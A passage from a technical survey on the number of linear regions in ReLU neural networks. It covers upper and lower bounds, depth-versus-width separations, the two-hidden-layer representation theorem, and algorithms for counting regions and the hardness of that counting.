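For networks with one input, the gap is closed. The upper bound reduces to (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1), and Serra and colleagues construct networks that attain it whenever every layer has at least three units. In the older construction, all the units face the same way, so they are all off to the left of the first breakpoint. The output there is constant, and later layers cannot cut that region. Serra and colleagues turn one unit around. With four units, their zigzag is

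5 − max(0, 5 − 9x) − max(0, 13.5x − 1.5) + max(0, 9x − 3) + max(0, 9x − 7),

which turns at 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 and 7/9 and covers the interval from 0 to 1 five times instead of four. Two such layers give 25 regions, where the older lower bound guarantees 20.

The same trick improves the lower bound for several inputs by replacing ⌊nᵢ/n0⌋ with ⌊nᵢ/n0⌋ + 1 in each layer that folds, if every layer has at least 3n0 units. For two inputs and three hidden layers of six units each, the lower bound rises from 1,782 to 5,632. The upper bound is 10,648, so the maximum for this network is known to within a factor of two.

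The gap between the two bounds widens quickly with more inputs and layers. When n is much larger than n0, a layer can cut a region into at most about n^n0/n0! pieces, while folding multiplies the count by only about (n/n0)^n0. The ratio is n0^n0/n0!, which does not depend on the width and equals 2 for two inputs and about 2,756 for ten. The gap is multiplied by this ratio once for every hidden layer except the last, so it grows exponentially with depth, although both bounds have the same power of n for a fixed depth and number of inputs. *Nearly-tight Bounds on Linear Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Hu and Zhang, 2018) tightens both bounds for ReLU networks. Huchette and colleagues survey later refinements, which compute the upper bound recursively or use the actual weights to identify units that never switch.

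Su and Liu (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions*, fix the number of parameters W and let the layer widths vary. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs n0 and hidden layers L, the largest number of regions grows as W^(n0⌈L/2⌉), up to a constant factor, where the brackets mean rounding up. The exponent grows with only half the number of layers because connecting two neighbouring layers with a and b units takes ab weights, so ab cannot exceed W. Together, the two layers can multiply the count by at most about (ab)^n0, and so by at most about W^n0. With two inputs, networks with one or two hidden layers both reach the order of W², and networks with three or four reach W⁴. The result does not settle whether a second layer raises the count by a constant factor.

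### When a shallow network has more regions

The comparisons so far had few inputs and many units. The order reverses when the input dimension is at least as large as the total number of units. Serra and colleagues prove that, in this case, one layer of L × n units has a strictly larger maximum number of regions than L layers of n units each, for any L ≥ 2. The single layer can realise all 2^(L × n) activation patterns, while the deep network can realise only a fraction of them, which falls to zero as the number of layers grows.

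With four inputs, four ReLU units in a single layer can produce all 16 on/off patterns, but two layers of two units each can produce at most 11. When both first-layer units are off, the second layer receives a constant input and has only one pattern. When exactly one is on, which happens in two ways, the second layer's inputs lie on a line, which its two units can cut into at most three pieces. When both are on, the second layer can produce up to four patterns. The total is therefore at most 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 11.

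The order of the layers also affects the maximum number of regions. Three units followed by one give at most 15 regions, because the last unit can split every first-layer region except the one where all three units are off. One unit followed by three gives at most 5. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect, in which a narrow layer reduces the maximum more when it is near the input than when it is near the output. According to Xie and colleagues, as cited by Huchette and colleagues, skip connections prevent this effect by carrying earlier outputs past the narrow layer.

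For two hidden layers, the reversal begins at a smaller input dimension. A one-layer network with the same total number of units has the larger maximum once the input dimension exceeds the width of the first layer and is at least the width of the second. For example, with 101 inputs, two layers of 100 units each have a lower maximum than one layer of 200 units, even though there are more units than inputs.

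Between the two regimes, the known bounds may not be enough to determine whether a deep or a shallow network can produce more regions. With three inputs and 12 units, the maximum for one layer is exactly 299 regions. The maximum for three layers of four units is between 176 and 1,631, where the lower bound comes from ignoring one input and using the construction for two. Serra and colleagues also divided 60 units evenly among one to six layers and computed their upper bound for each depth. The depth with the highest bound decreased as the number of inputs grew, but the true maximum may not follow this pattern.

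Images have many inputs, so the reversal can apply to real data. Serra and colleagues trained networks with 22 hidden units on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For inputs of that size, a single layer of 22 units has a higher maximum than a deeper network with the same number of units. Deep networks can still have exponentially many regions when there are many inputs. With L layers of n units and at least n/3 inputs, their maximum grows at least as fast as 2 to the power ⅔ × L × n. Depth has an exponential advantage over width when the input dimension stays fixed and one keeps adding sufficiently wide layers, but it has none when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units.

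### Other architectures

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at many positions of an image, so their hyperplanes are not in general position. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) generalise Zaslavsky's formula to cover this case and find the exact maximum number of regions for one layer. Suppose the input is three pixels in a row and the layer has three filters that each cover two neighbouring pixels. Each filter fits in two positions, so the layer has six units. The three units at the same position depend on only two pixels, so their planes cannot meet at a single point. The formula gives a maximum of 40 regions, compared with 42 for six fully connected units, but the convolutional layer has 9 parameters and the fully connected one has 24. For deep networks, Xiong and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds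 and conclude that convolutional networks can produce more regions per parameter than fully connected ones.

An activation function with more than one breakpoint gives each unit several parallel hyperplanes. Hu and Zhang find the exact one-layer maximum, which for p breakpoints simplifies to Zaslavsky's sum with each C(n, j) multiplied by pʲ. For example, hard tanh has two breakpoints, since it is flat below −1 and above 1 and linear in between. Four hard tanh units can cut the plane into 33 regions, compared with 11 for four units with one breakpoint each. Su and Liu study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which place a learned piecewise-linear function on every connection. These networks can use additional parameters for breakpoints without widening any layer, and their maximum grows like W to the power n0 × L, where L counts the layers of learned functions.

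A maxout unit outputs the largest of k affine functions, so it has up to k regions. The boundaries between them lie on the hyperplanes where two of the functions are equal, of which there are at most k(k − 1)/2. Serra and colleagues obtain the first upper bound for deep maxout networks by counting k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes for every unit. The bound is lower for networks with narrow layers, but it includes no reduction for inactive units, because maxout units have no off state. Montúfar and colleagues show that a maxout network with L layers of n0 units can have at least k^(L − 1 + n0) regions, which again grows exponentially with depth. In 2022 Montúfar, Ren and Zhang found considerably tighter upper bounds for k ≥ 3.

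The number of regions can still grow exponentially with depth in ternary networks, where every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025) show this in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* by adapting the folding construction, which works with whole-number weights. A weight of 4, for example, can be replaced by a layer without ReLU that makes four copies of a number, which the next layer adds up. They alternate these copying layers with ReLU layers, and each ReLU layer multiplies the guaranteed number of regions by ⌊n/(2(n0 + 1))⌋ to the power n0. With two inputs and 12 units per layer, this factor is 4, compared with 36 for a folding layer with unrestricted weights.

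## What a region count proves about expressive power

An architecture cannot represent a function with more linear regions than the architecture's maximum. This argument is simplest along a straight line through the input space, where the regions become intervals and the upper bound has a short proof.

### Counting pieces along a line

Take a network with L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L units, where L leaves out the output layer. Along any straight line, and for any number of inputs, the network has at most

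(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1)

linear pieces. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove this one layer at a time. Let t be the position along the line. The input is an affine function of t, so there is one piece to begin with. Now suppose that the outputs of one layer are all affine in t on some interval. Each unit of the next layer receives a weighted sum of those outputs plus a bias, which is also affine in t, so it changes sign at most once on the interval. A layer of n units therefore adds at most n breakpoints and cuts the interval into at most n + 1 parts, and on each part every output of the layer is again affine. The output layer adds no breakpoints.

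Composing 20 tent functions gives a sawtooth with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 linear pieces. A network with 20 hidden layers of two units each computes it, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units. A network with two hidden layers of n units each can produce at most (n + 1)² pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 units per layer.

| Hidden layers of equal width | Units per layer, lower bound | Units per layer that suffice | Total units that suffice |
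|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 31 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

In the third column, one wider zigzag layer replaces several tents, so two layers of 1,024 units, for example, give 1,024² pieces. For this function, the bound is therefore within one unit per layer of the true minimum at every depth in the table. Making the layers unequal doesn't help, because for a fixed total number of units, the product of the widths is largest when they are equal.

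The bound is much less informative about what a network will learn in training. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal hidden layers on one-dimensional targets with a known number of pieces, and counted a run as successful if its error never exceeded 0.02. For targets with 4, 8, 12 and 16 pieces, the bound requires between 2 and 5 units in total, but the smallest networks that succeeded had between 108 and 150. No network succeeded on targets with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units.

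### From exact representation to approximation

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, shows that a small network that cannot reproduce the sawtooth cannot come close to it either. The proof counts how often a function crosses the level ½.

The sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces runs between 0 and 1 on each piece, so it crosses ½ once per piece. These crossings divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2²⁰ + 1 short intervals, on which the sawtooth is alternately below and above ½. A function g with P linear pieces crosses ½ at most P times, so its crossings create at most P + 1 intervals. If P is much smaller than 2²⁰, g stays on one side of ½ for long stretches while the sawtooth alternates, so g is on the opposite side from the sawtooth about half the time. For any P, g is entirely on the opposite side on at least a fraction ½ − (P + 1)/(2²⁰ + 1) of the sawtooth's intervals.

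On each interval where g is on the wrong side of ½, it differs from the sawtooth by at least the sawtooth's distance from ½. The region between the sawtooth and ½ is a triangle of height ½ and base 2⁻²⁰, except at the two ends, where its area is half as large. Adding up the areas of these triangles gives a lower bound on the average error. If g has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it has at most 1,001 pieces, and its average error is at least 0.124. For comparison, the constant function ½ has an average error of 0.25.

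To bring the average error down to 1/16, g needs at least 262,143 pieces. That takes at least 262,142 units in one hidden layer, or 511 in each of two. Compared with exact representation, allowing an error this large therefore reduces the number of units by at most a factor of about four with one hidden layer and two with two hidden layers.

Telgarsky's general theorem holds for every whole number k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs. In each case, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units. Both layer counts include the output layer. The deep network applies the tent k³ + 4 times to the first input and ignores the rest. The proof fixes the other inputs, uses the crossing argument along the resulting line, and averages over all such lines.

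The theorem is weak for small k, because 2ᵏ is then smaller than 3k³ + 12 and the shallow networks it rules out have fewer units than the deep one. The deep network has fewer units than the shallow networks' limit only from k = 13 onwards. At k = 13 it has 4,402 layers and 6,603 units, and the limit is 8,192 units. The k³ term appears because the theorem also covers units that compute polynomials, whose degrees multiply from layer to layer.

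The product bound gives stronger results for networks that use only ReLU. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a version in which about k² tents are enough and the error is at least 1/32, for all sufficiently large k. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) keeps the depths at k³ and k but raises the number of units the shallow network needs from order 2ᵏ to order 2^(k²).

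*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) had already given the reason for the separation. Adding two functions of one variable with k and l pieces, as widening a layer does, gives at most k + l pieces, while composing them, as deepening a network does, can give kl.

The theorem gives one hard function for each k, and Telgarsky leaves open which other functions shallow networks approximate badly. Eldan and Shamir provide evidence for the value of depth without counting regions. They found a function that a network with two hidden layers can represent, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs. Their proof uses Fourier analysis of functions that depend only on the distance from the origin.

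### A function with three regions that one hidden layer cannot represent

A ReLU network can't represent a function that has more linear regions than its architecture can produce, but a function with few regions isn't necessarily easy to represent. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) has three linear regions. A single hidden layer with two units can divide the plane into four, yet no network with one hidden layer can represent this function, however wide it is.

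The reason is the shape of the boundaries. The function equals 0 where both inputs are negative and the larger input everywhere else. Its slope changes along three rays from the origin: the negative half of each axis, and the half of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ where both inputs are positive.

A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of terms of the form c · max(0, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b). The slope of each term jumps across a straight line, and the jump is the same all along the line. If several units share a line, their jumps add up to another constant, so the network's slope changes either along the whole line or nowhere on it, except possibly at points where other lines cross it. The slope of max(0, x₁, x₂) changes across the negative half of the x₂-axis but not across the positive half, where the function equals x₂ on both sides. A network with one hidden layer therefore cannot compute this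 function.

Two hidden layers are enough. The larger of the two inputs is

max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

which takes three units, and one unit in a second layer then computes max(0, max(x₁, x₂)). An architecture with three units followed by one has at most 14 regions in the plane, while a single layer of 100 units can have 5,051. The architecture with the far smaller maximum represents a function that the other cannot, so the maximal region count does not rank architectures by expressivity.

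This impossibility applies only to exact equality. A wide enough hidden layer can approximate max(0, x₁, x₂) as closely as desired on any bounded part of the plane, whereas small shallow networks cannot reduce their error on the sawtooth below a fixed positive amount.

### How many layers a maximum needs

The maximum of n numbers has n linear regions, one for each number that can be the largest, but it is the hardest case for exact representation, as measured by hidden layers. In 2005 Wang and Sun proved that every continuous piecewise-linear function of n0 inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus a maximum of n0 + 1 affine functions. A network can compute all the terms side by side, so if some number of hidden layers is enough for the maximum of n0 + 1 numbers, it is enough for every such function.

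A ReLU network can compute the maximum of n numbers as a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs, then comparing the winners, and so on. Each round takes one hidden layer, so the network uses log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network can compute the maximum with fewer. Region counts could not help to settle this, because the maximum has only n linear regions and a single hidden layer can easily produce that many.

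The conjecture was false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (*Better Neural Network Expressivity*, 2025) found a formula with two hidden layers for the maximum of five numbers, where a tournament needs three. Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, July 2026) used a computer search to extend this to twelve numbers, and conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough. Wang and Basu (*Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, 2026) independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers, but still described it as completely open whether any fixed number of layers would be enough.

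In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can exactly represent any continuous piecewise-linear function, with any number of inputs. One hidden layer cannot represent max(0, x₁, x₂), so two is the minimum that works for every such function. AI models contributed substantially to both of the paper's proofs, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a version of one for the proof checker Lean.

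The proofs translate functions into solid shapes. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four). Adding two functions corresponds to adding their shapes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes. One hidden layer can produce parallelepipeds, which are sums of line segments. A second layer can join a parallelepiped to another point to make a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues build the simplex by adding and subtracting such pyramids. This leaves pieces of lower dimension, which they handle by induction.

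*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum of six numbers that shows roughly what these networks look like. The numbers sit at the corners of a hexagon, and the first layer computes the maximum of each of the twelve pairs that are one or two steps apart. Twelve times the overall maximum then equals twice the sum of the six maxima along the edges, with 39 absolute values of combinations of the twelve pairwise maxima each added or subtracted. The absolute values introduce many boundaries that the maximum itself doesn't have, and these cancel in the sum.

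Saving layers in this way requires more units. A tournament for six numbers takes 17 units in three hidden layers, while Myrisiotis's network takes 58 in two (17 in the first and 41 in the second). Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit construction for any n. The width of its first layer grows like n² and the width of its second like 2 to the power n log n. For six numbers, the widths are 22 and 315,872. According to Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, no known construction with two hidden layers has been shown to have polynomial size when size includes the digits in the weights.

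The result also depends on allowing weights with arbitrary denominators. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that with whole-number weights, the maximum of n numbers needs log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the method to fractions, showing that if some prime p divides none of the denominators, the network needs at least logₚ n hidden layers. Floating-point numbers are whole numbers divided by powers of two, so the bound with p = 3 applies to all floating-point weights, and computing the exact maximum of ten numbers with them takes at least three hidden layers. The region count is n for all of these networks, so it doesn't reflect these differences in required depth.

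The two-layer theorem is also consistent with the separations for the sawtooth. A network with one or two hidden layers can represent the sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces, but with two it needs more than 2,000 units, while a deep network needs 40. Beyond two hidden layers, more depth changes only how large the network must be, and region counts give lower bounds on that size.

### A million pieces and almost constant

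If a deep network computes a sawtooth with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) pieces, multiplying its output weights by 0.001 leaves the number of pieces unchanged but shrinks the function's range to between 0 and 0.001. A single hidden layer still needs more than a million units to represent the function exactly, but a network with no hidden units can approximate it to within 0.0005 by outputting the constant 0.0005.

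The crossing argument still applies at the level 0.0005, but every error in it shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so the lower bound on a small network's error falls from ⅛ to 0.000125. We therefore cannot infer anything about approximation error from the number of pieces without also knowing the height of the teeth.

A more robust count is the fewest pieces of any piecewise linear function that stays within a given tolerance of the target everywhere. For the small sawtooth, one piece is enough at a tolerance of 0.0005. Any smaller tolerance requires all 1,048,576 pieces, because the approximating function must be above 0.0005 at every peak and below it at every valley, and each linear piece can cross that level at most once. The count for the original sawtooth jumps in the same way at a tolerance of ½.

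The ordinary region count corresponds to a tolerance of zero, so it is an unstable description of what a network does. If a piecewise-linear function of x has only a few pieces, adding the small sawtooth gives it about a million pieces and changes its values by at most 0.001. Two networks can therefore agree to within any practical precision while their region counts differ by a factor of a million.

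*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) raises a related objection to the sawtooth as evidence for depth. The paper measures a function's complexity by a norm that depends on the size of the weights instead of the number of units. For the sawtooth with 2ᴸ pieces, this norm is at least (2ᴸ − 1) × 2ᴸ at every depth, which is about 1.1 trillion for L = 20. The deep network has few units with modest weights, but each layer doubles the slope, and these doublings compound in the norm. By this measure, depth has little or no advantage. The separation in the number of units still holds and matters for memory and computation, but it doesn't show that the sawtooth is simple for deep networks in every sense.

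A region count can show that a network of a given depth needs at least a certain number of units to represent a function exactly. If the function's oscillations have a known height, the count can also show that the network needs nearly as many units to approximate it. It doesn't support the claim that an architecture with more possible regions can represent everything that one with fewer can, and it gives no reason to think that a network with more regions computes a noticeably more complicated function.

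## Algorithms for counting regions and the limits on computing the count

Several algorithms can compute the exact number of linear regions in a small ReLU network with known weights. For large networks, only the regions along a line or across a plane can be counted in practice.

### Counting along a line

The upper bound on the number of pieces along a line comes from following the line through the network one layer at a time. Qi and colleagues turn that argument into an exact counting algorithm. It keeps a list of intervals along the line and stores every unit's output on each interval as an affine function of the position t. At each layer, it computes the units' inputs on each interval and splits the interval wherever an input crosses zero.

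Take a network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of two units, and output c + d:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, y)
c = max(0, a − b)
d = max(0, a + b − 2½)

Follow it along the segment from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), where x = t − 1 and y = 3 − t for t between 0 and 4. In the first layer, the input to a crosses zero at t = 1 and the input to b at t = 3, which gives three intervals. The second layer splits each of them once more:

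| Interval | a | b | Input to c | Input to d | New split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 − t | t − 3 | ½ − t | t = ½ |
| 1 to 3 | t − 1 | 3 − t | 2t − 4 | −½ | t = 2 |
| 3 to 4 | t − 1 | 0 | t − 1 | t − 3½ | t = 3½ |

The result is six intervals, on which the output has slopes −1, 0, 0, 2, 1 and 2. The second and third intervals have the same slope because c and d are both off around t = 1, so the function has only five linear pieces. Qi and colleagues' pseudocode returns the number of intervals, six. Counting linear pieces requires merging neighbouring intervals with equal slopes.

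Activation regions are convex, so a line can pass through each of them only once, and the number of intervals equals the number of activation regions the line passes through. The number of merged pieces can exceed the number of linear regions the line passes through, because a connected linear region need not be convex. For example, the function max(−y, min(0, −x)) has three connected linear regions, but along the segment from (−4, −1) to (4, 3) it equals −y, 0, −x and then −y again. The algorithm counts four pieces because the segment passes through the −y region twice.

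The number of inputs hardly affects the amount of computation, since the algorithm uses only the line's starting point and direction. Qi and colleagues ran it on networks with up to 384 hidden units, using 200 random lines per network. It misses every region that the line does not pass through.

### Crossing from region to region

To count the regions in an area or a volume, one can start in one region, find its walls and step across each of them. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, do this for the whole input space:

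1. Pass any input through the network, record its activation pattern and write down the linear inequality that each unit contributes.
2. Test which inequalities form a wall (a facet) of the region and which are redundant, by solving one linear program per unit. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.
3. For each wall, flip the state of its unit. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side, which joins a queue if it is new.
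4. Repeat from step 2 with the next pattern in the queue, until the queue is empty.

Suppose three units compute max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, x + y + 1), and the search starts at (1, 1), where all three are on, so the inequalities are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ −1. The search tests the first inequality by relaxing it to x ≥ −1 and minimising x. The minimum is −1, which violates the original inequality, so x = 0 is a wall. By symmetry, y = 0 is also a wall. The search tests the third inequality by relaxing it to x + y ≥ −2 and minimising x + y. The minimum is 0 because x and y cannot be negative, so this inequality is redundant. Crossing the two walls leads to the patterns 011 and 101, and the search ends after seven regions and 21 linear programs. It never reaches the pattern 110, which no input produces.

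Qi and colleagues restrict the same kind of search to a square or a cube by discarding regions outside it. Both searches count full-dimensional activation regions. Merging neighbours that share an affine map gives the open connected regions, and listing the distinct maps gives the affine regions.

The search assumes that each wall belongs to a single unit, which is true for almost all weights. This assumption fails for the network behind the max(−y, min(0, −x)) example, where several units switch together on the x-axis. If one of their inequalities is relaxed, the others still enforce the boundary, so each inequality appears redundant. A search that starts above the axis would therefore find only three of the five full-dimensional activation regions. Rounding errors can also make the search miss a region. With five inputs and one layer of 16 units, Zaslavsky's formula gives exactly 6,885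 regions, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87, so at least one run probably missed a region.

The number of regions soon becomes the main obstacle to enumerating them. Gaines and Bi completed the search for networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, which had about 5 million regions on average. This takes about 320 million linear programs, one per unit and region. For a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units that predicts Californian house prices, they gave up after 8 million regions. They did not attempt to enumerate the regions of image classifiers in pixel space. For handwritten digits, they enumerated only the regions of the last three layers, which have eight units each and take as input five numbers computed by the earlier layers.

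Wang's algorithm in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* builds the regions layer by layer instead. For each unit, it stores a list of convex pieces and the affine function on each piece. It intersects the pieces of all the units in a layer, combines their functions using the next layer's weights, and cuts each piece where the result crosses zero. At the end, it groups touching pieces that have the same function, the step that Stargalla and colleagues repaired. On handwritten digits, Wang could barely finish the computation for networks with fewer than 20 units, even with a cluster of machines.

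### Planar slices and SplineCam

A plane through the input space is easier to handle than the whole space, because its regions are polygons. Each input on the plane can be written as p + su + tv, where p is a point on the plane and u and v are two directions along it, so the network restricted to the plane is a ReLU network with only two inputs, s and t. SplineCam, which Humayun, Balestriero, Balakrishnan and Baraniuk introduced in 2023, computes the exact division of such a plane into regions and can also draw the classifier's decision boundary on it.

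The layer-by-layer method for a slice starts with one polygon, such as a square. On each polygon, the input to a unit in the next layer is an affine function of s and t, so the unit cuts the polygon along a straight line if this input has different signs at different corners, and leaves it whole if the signs are all the same. For example, if the input is −1 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 3 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 1), the cut joins the midpoints of the two sides that meet at (0, 0), where the input is zero. The method then processes the resulting polygons with the next unit or layer.

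Counting regions on a plane through the input space also works for a convolutional network with thousands of input pixels. The amount of computation depends on the size of the network and the number of polygons in the slice. Activation regions are convex, so the plane meets each one in at most one polygon. For a typical plane, the number of polygons is therefore the number of full-dimensional activation regions it passes through, which excludes regions that lie entirely off the plane.

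### Mixed-integer programming

Serra and colleagues describe the network by equations and inequalities and use an optimisation solver to list its activation patterns. Let v be a unit's input, meaning the weighted sum plus bias before ReLU. They introduce its output h, a second variable g for the output of a mirror-image unit max(0, −v), and a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

v = h − g
0 ≤ h ≤ Mz
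0 ≤ g ≤ M(1 − z)

Here M is a constant upper bound on |v|. If v = 3, setting z = 0 would force h = 0 and g = −3, which the constraints forbid, so z = 1, h = 3 and g = 0. If v = −2, the same reasoning gives z = 0. The list of z values is therefore the activation pattern. The program is "mixed-integer" because z must be a whole number while the other variables can take any value.

If v is exactly 0, both values of z are possible, so the solver could count a pattern that no input produces. Serra and colleagues prevent this by maximising the smallest output among the units with z = 1 and counting only solutions in which that output is positive. The solver searches a tree of choices for the z variables and prunes branches that no input can satisfy. After finding a solution, it continues searching the same tree until it has found them all.

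This method handles many inputs but few units. Serra and colleagues used it on their 22-unit digit classifiers, with each of the 784 pixels between 0 and 1. The median running time for networks with a layer of 19 units followed by a layer of three was about 450,000 times the median for those with a layer of one followed by a layer of 21. If the inputs are unbounded, v can exceed any M, but a large enough M still gives the correct count, because the solver only has to find one point in each region. The program counts every activation region, including those with zero volume.

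### Estimating the number of patterns

Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, estimate the number of patterns without listing them. They add random parity constraints to the mixed-integer program. Each constraint picks a few units and fixes whether the number of active ones is even or odd. About half of the remaining patterns satisfy each constraint, so ten constraints reduce 1,000 patterns to about one. The number of constraints the program can take before it has no solution therefore indicates the logarithm of the count.

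Because the constraints are random, the procedure has to run many times. If clearly more than half of the runs still have a solution after r constraints, there are probably more than 2^(r−1) patterns. For example, if 28 runs all have a solution after ten constraints, the probability that the network has more than 512 patterns is at least 99.5%. Constraints on only two to five units still give valid lower bounds, but weaker ones than constraints on many units.

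On the same 22-unit classifiers, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when the networks had many regions, and its bounds were similar in order of magnitude to the true counts. Exact counting can be faster for networks with few regions.

A simpler approach is to pass random inputs through the network and count the different patterns that appear. This also gives a lower bound, but it tends to miss small regions. Qi and colleagues cite work by Balestriero and LeCun showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding these regions as the input dimension grows.

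Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, compute an upper bound on the number of regions near a single data point. They estimate how far each unit's input can move within a ball around the point. If only C units can change sign, the ball meets at most 2^C regions. This bound can be far too high because it counts every combination of signs for the C units, whether or not that combination occurs in the ball. Their experiments used digit images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels.

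### Why exact counting is hard

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove these limits entirely, because Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is computationally hard. Their results depend on the definition of a region and use two standard classes of problems, NP and #P (pronounced "sharp P"). NP contains yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows at most like a power of the problem's size. #P contains the corresponding problems of counting the solutions. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and most researchers believe that no quick algorithm exists for such problems.

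| Kind of region | Is there more than one? | Exact count | Approximate count, two or more hidden layers | Known algorithms for any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, with or without low-dimensional regions | Easy | #P-hard | Hardness not proved | Polynomial memory |
| Affine | Easy with one hidden layer, NP-hard with more | #P-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial memory |
| Open connected | As for affine | #P-hard | NP-hard | Exponential time |
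| Closed connected | As for affine | #P-hard | NP-hard | Finite time |
| Convex | As for affine | #P-hard | NP-hard | None known |

With one hidden layer, it is easy to decide whether there is more than one region. For activation regions, there is more than one whenever some unit has a nonzero input weight. For the other definitions, there is more than one exactly when the function has a corner. An algorithm can check this by grouping the units that share a boundary hyperplane and adding up the changes of slope they cause there. For example, the changes from max(0, x) and max(0, −x) cancel if the output is the first unit minus the second, which equals x, but not if it is their sum, |x|.

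Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues prove this from a known hard problem, counting the cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides space. They turn any such set into a one-layer network of the kind on which all six definitions agree. The network has one unit per hyperplane, oriented so that all the units are on at some chosen point, and it adds up the units' outputs. Each cell is then one activation region of the network.

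The definitions agree because no two cells have the same slope. The slope on a cell is the sum of the weight vectors of its active units. Units active in two different cells contribute equally to both slopes. At a point inside the first cell, the first cell's other active units receive positive inputs and the second cell's receive negative ones, so the two groups' weight vectors have different sums. All six definitions therefore give the number of cells, and a fast algorithm for any of them would solve the hyperplane problem.

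The hyperplane problem is hard because it includes a counting problem on graphs. For example, the units max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₁ − x₃) produce six cells, one for each ordering of the three variables. Each hyperplane corresponds to an edge of a triangle whose vertices are the variables, and the side of the hyperplane a cell lies on sets the direction of an arrow along that edge. The six cells correspond to the six ways to draw the arrows without a closed loop. The same correspondence holds for a general graph, where counting the ways to draw the arrows is #P-hard.

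Such networks have unusual weights. For almost all weights, the hyperplanes of a one-layer network are in general position, and Zaslavsky's formula immediately gives the number of activation regions over the whole input space. The theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every network, but it doesn't show that the regions of typical trained networks are hard to count. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for trained networks. It is also open whether one can approximate the count for one hidden layer to within a polynomial factor.

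### Deciding and approximating with more layers

For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by encoding a logical formula as a network. The formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", and deciding whether some choice of true or false for the variables satisfies every clause is NP-hard. Wang had earlier proved a similar result for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

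The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the first layer, one unit per clause measures how badly the input violates the clause, and four units per variable compute a penalty for values other than 0 and 1. A single unit in the second layer computes

max(0, ε − penalties − violations),

with ε = 1/(n0 + 1), where n0 is the number of variables. At a satisfying input the output is ε, while far from such inputs it is 0. If nothing satisfies the formula, the output is 0 everywhere and there is one region. Take the formula "not x₁, and x₁ or x₂". Only x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 satisfy it, so the network's output is zero except for a small bump around (0, 1), where it reaches ⅓. To tell whether there is more than one region, an algorithm has to find out whether such a bump exists anywhere.

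The same idea shows that the count is hard to approximate. With a third hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues reshape the bumps so that each satisfying input produces 2^n0 regions. The network then has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n0 + 1 if it has one. With 20 variables, the count is either 1 or at least 1,048,577, so even an extremely rough estimate would show whether the formula has a solution. Approximating the count within any factor below 2^n0 + 1 is therefore NP-hard. For two hidden layers, they add up k copies of the earlier network, each with its own inputs, which gives either one region or at least 2^k. This rules out approximation within a slightly smaller factor, such as 2^(n0^0.99).

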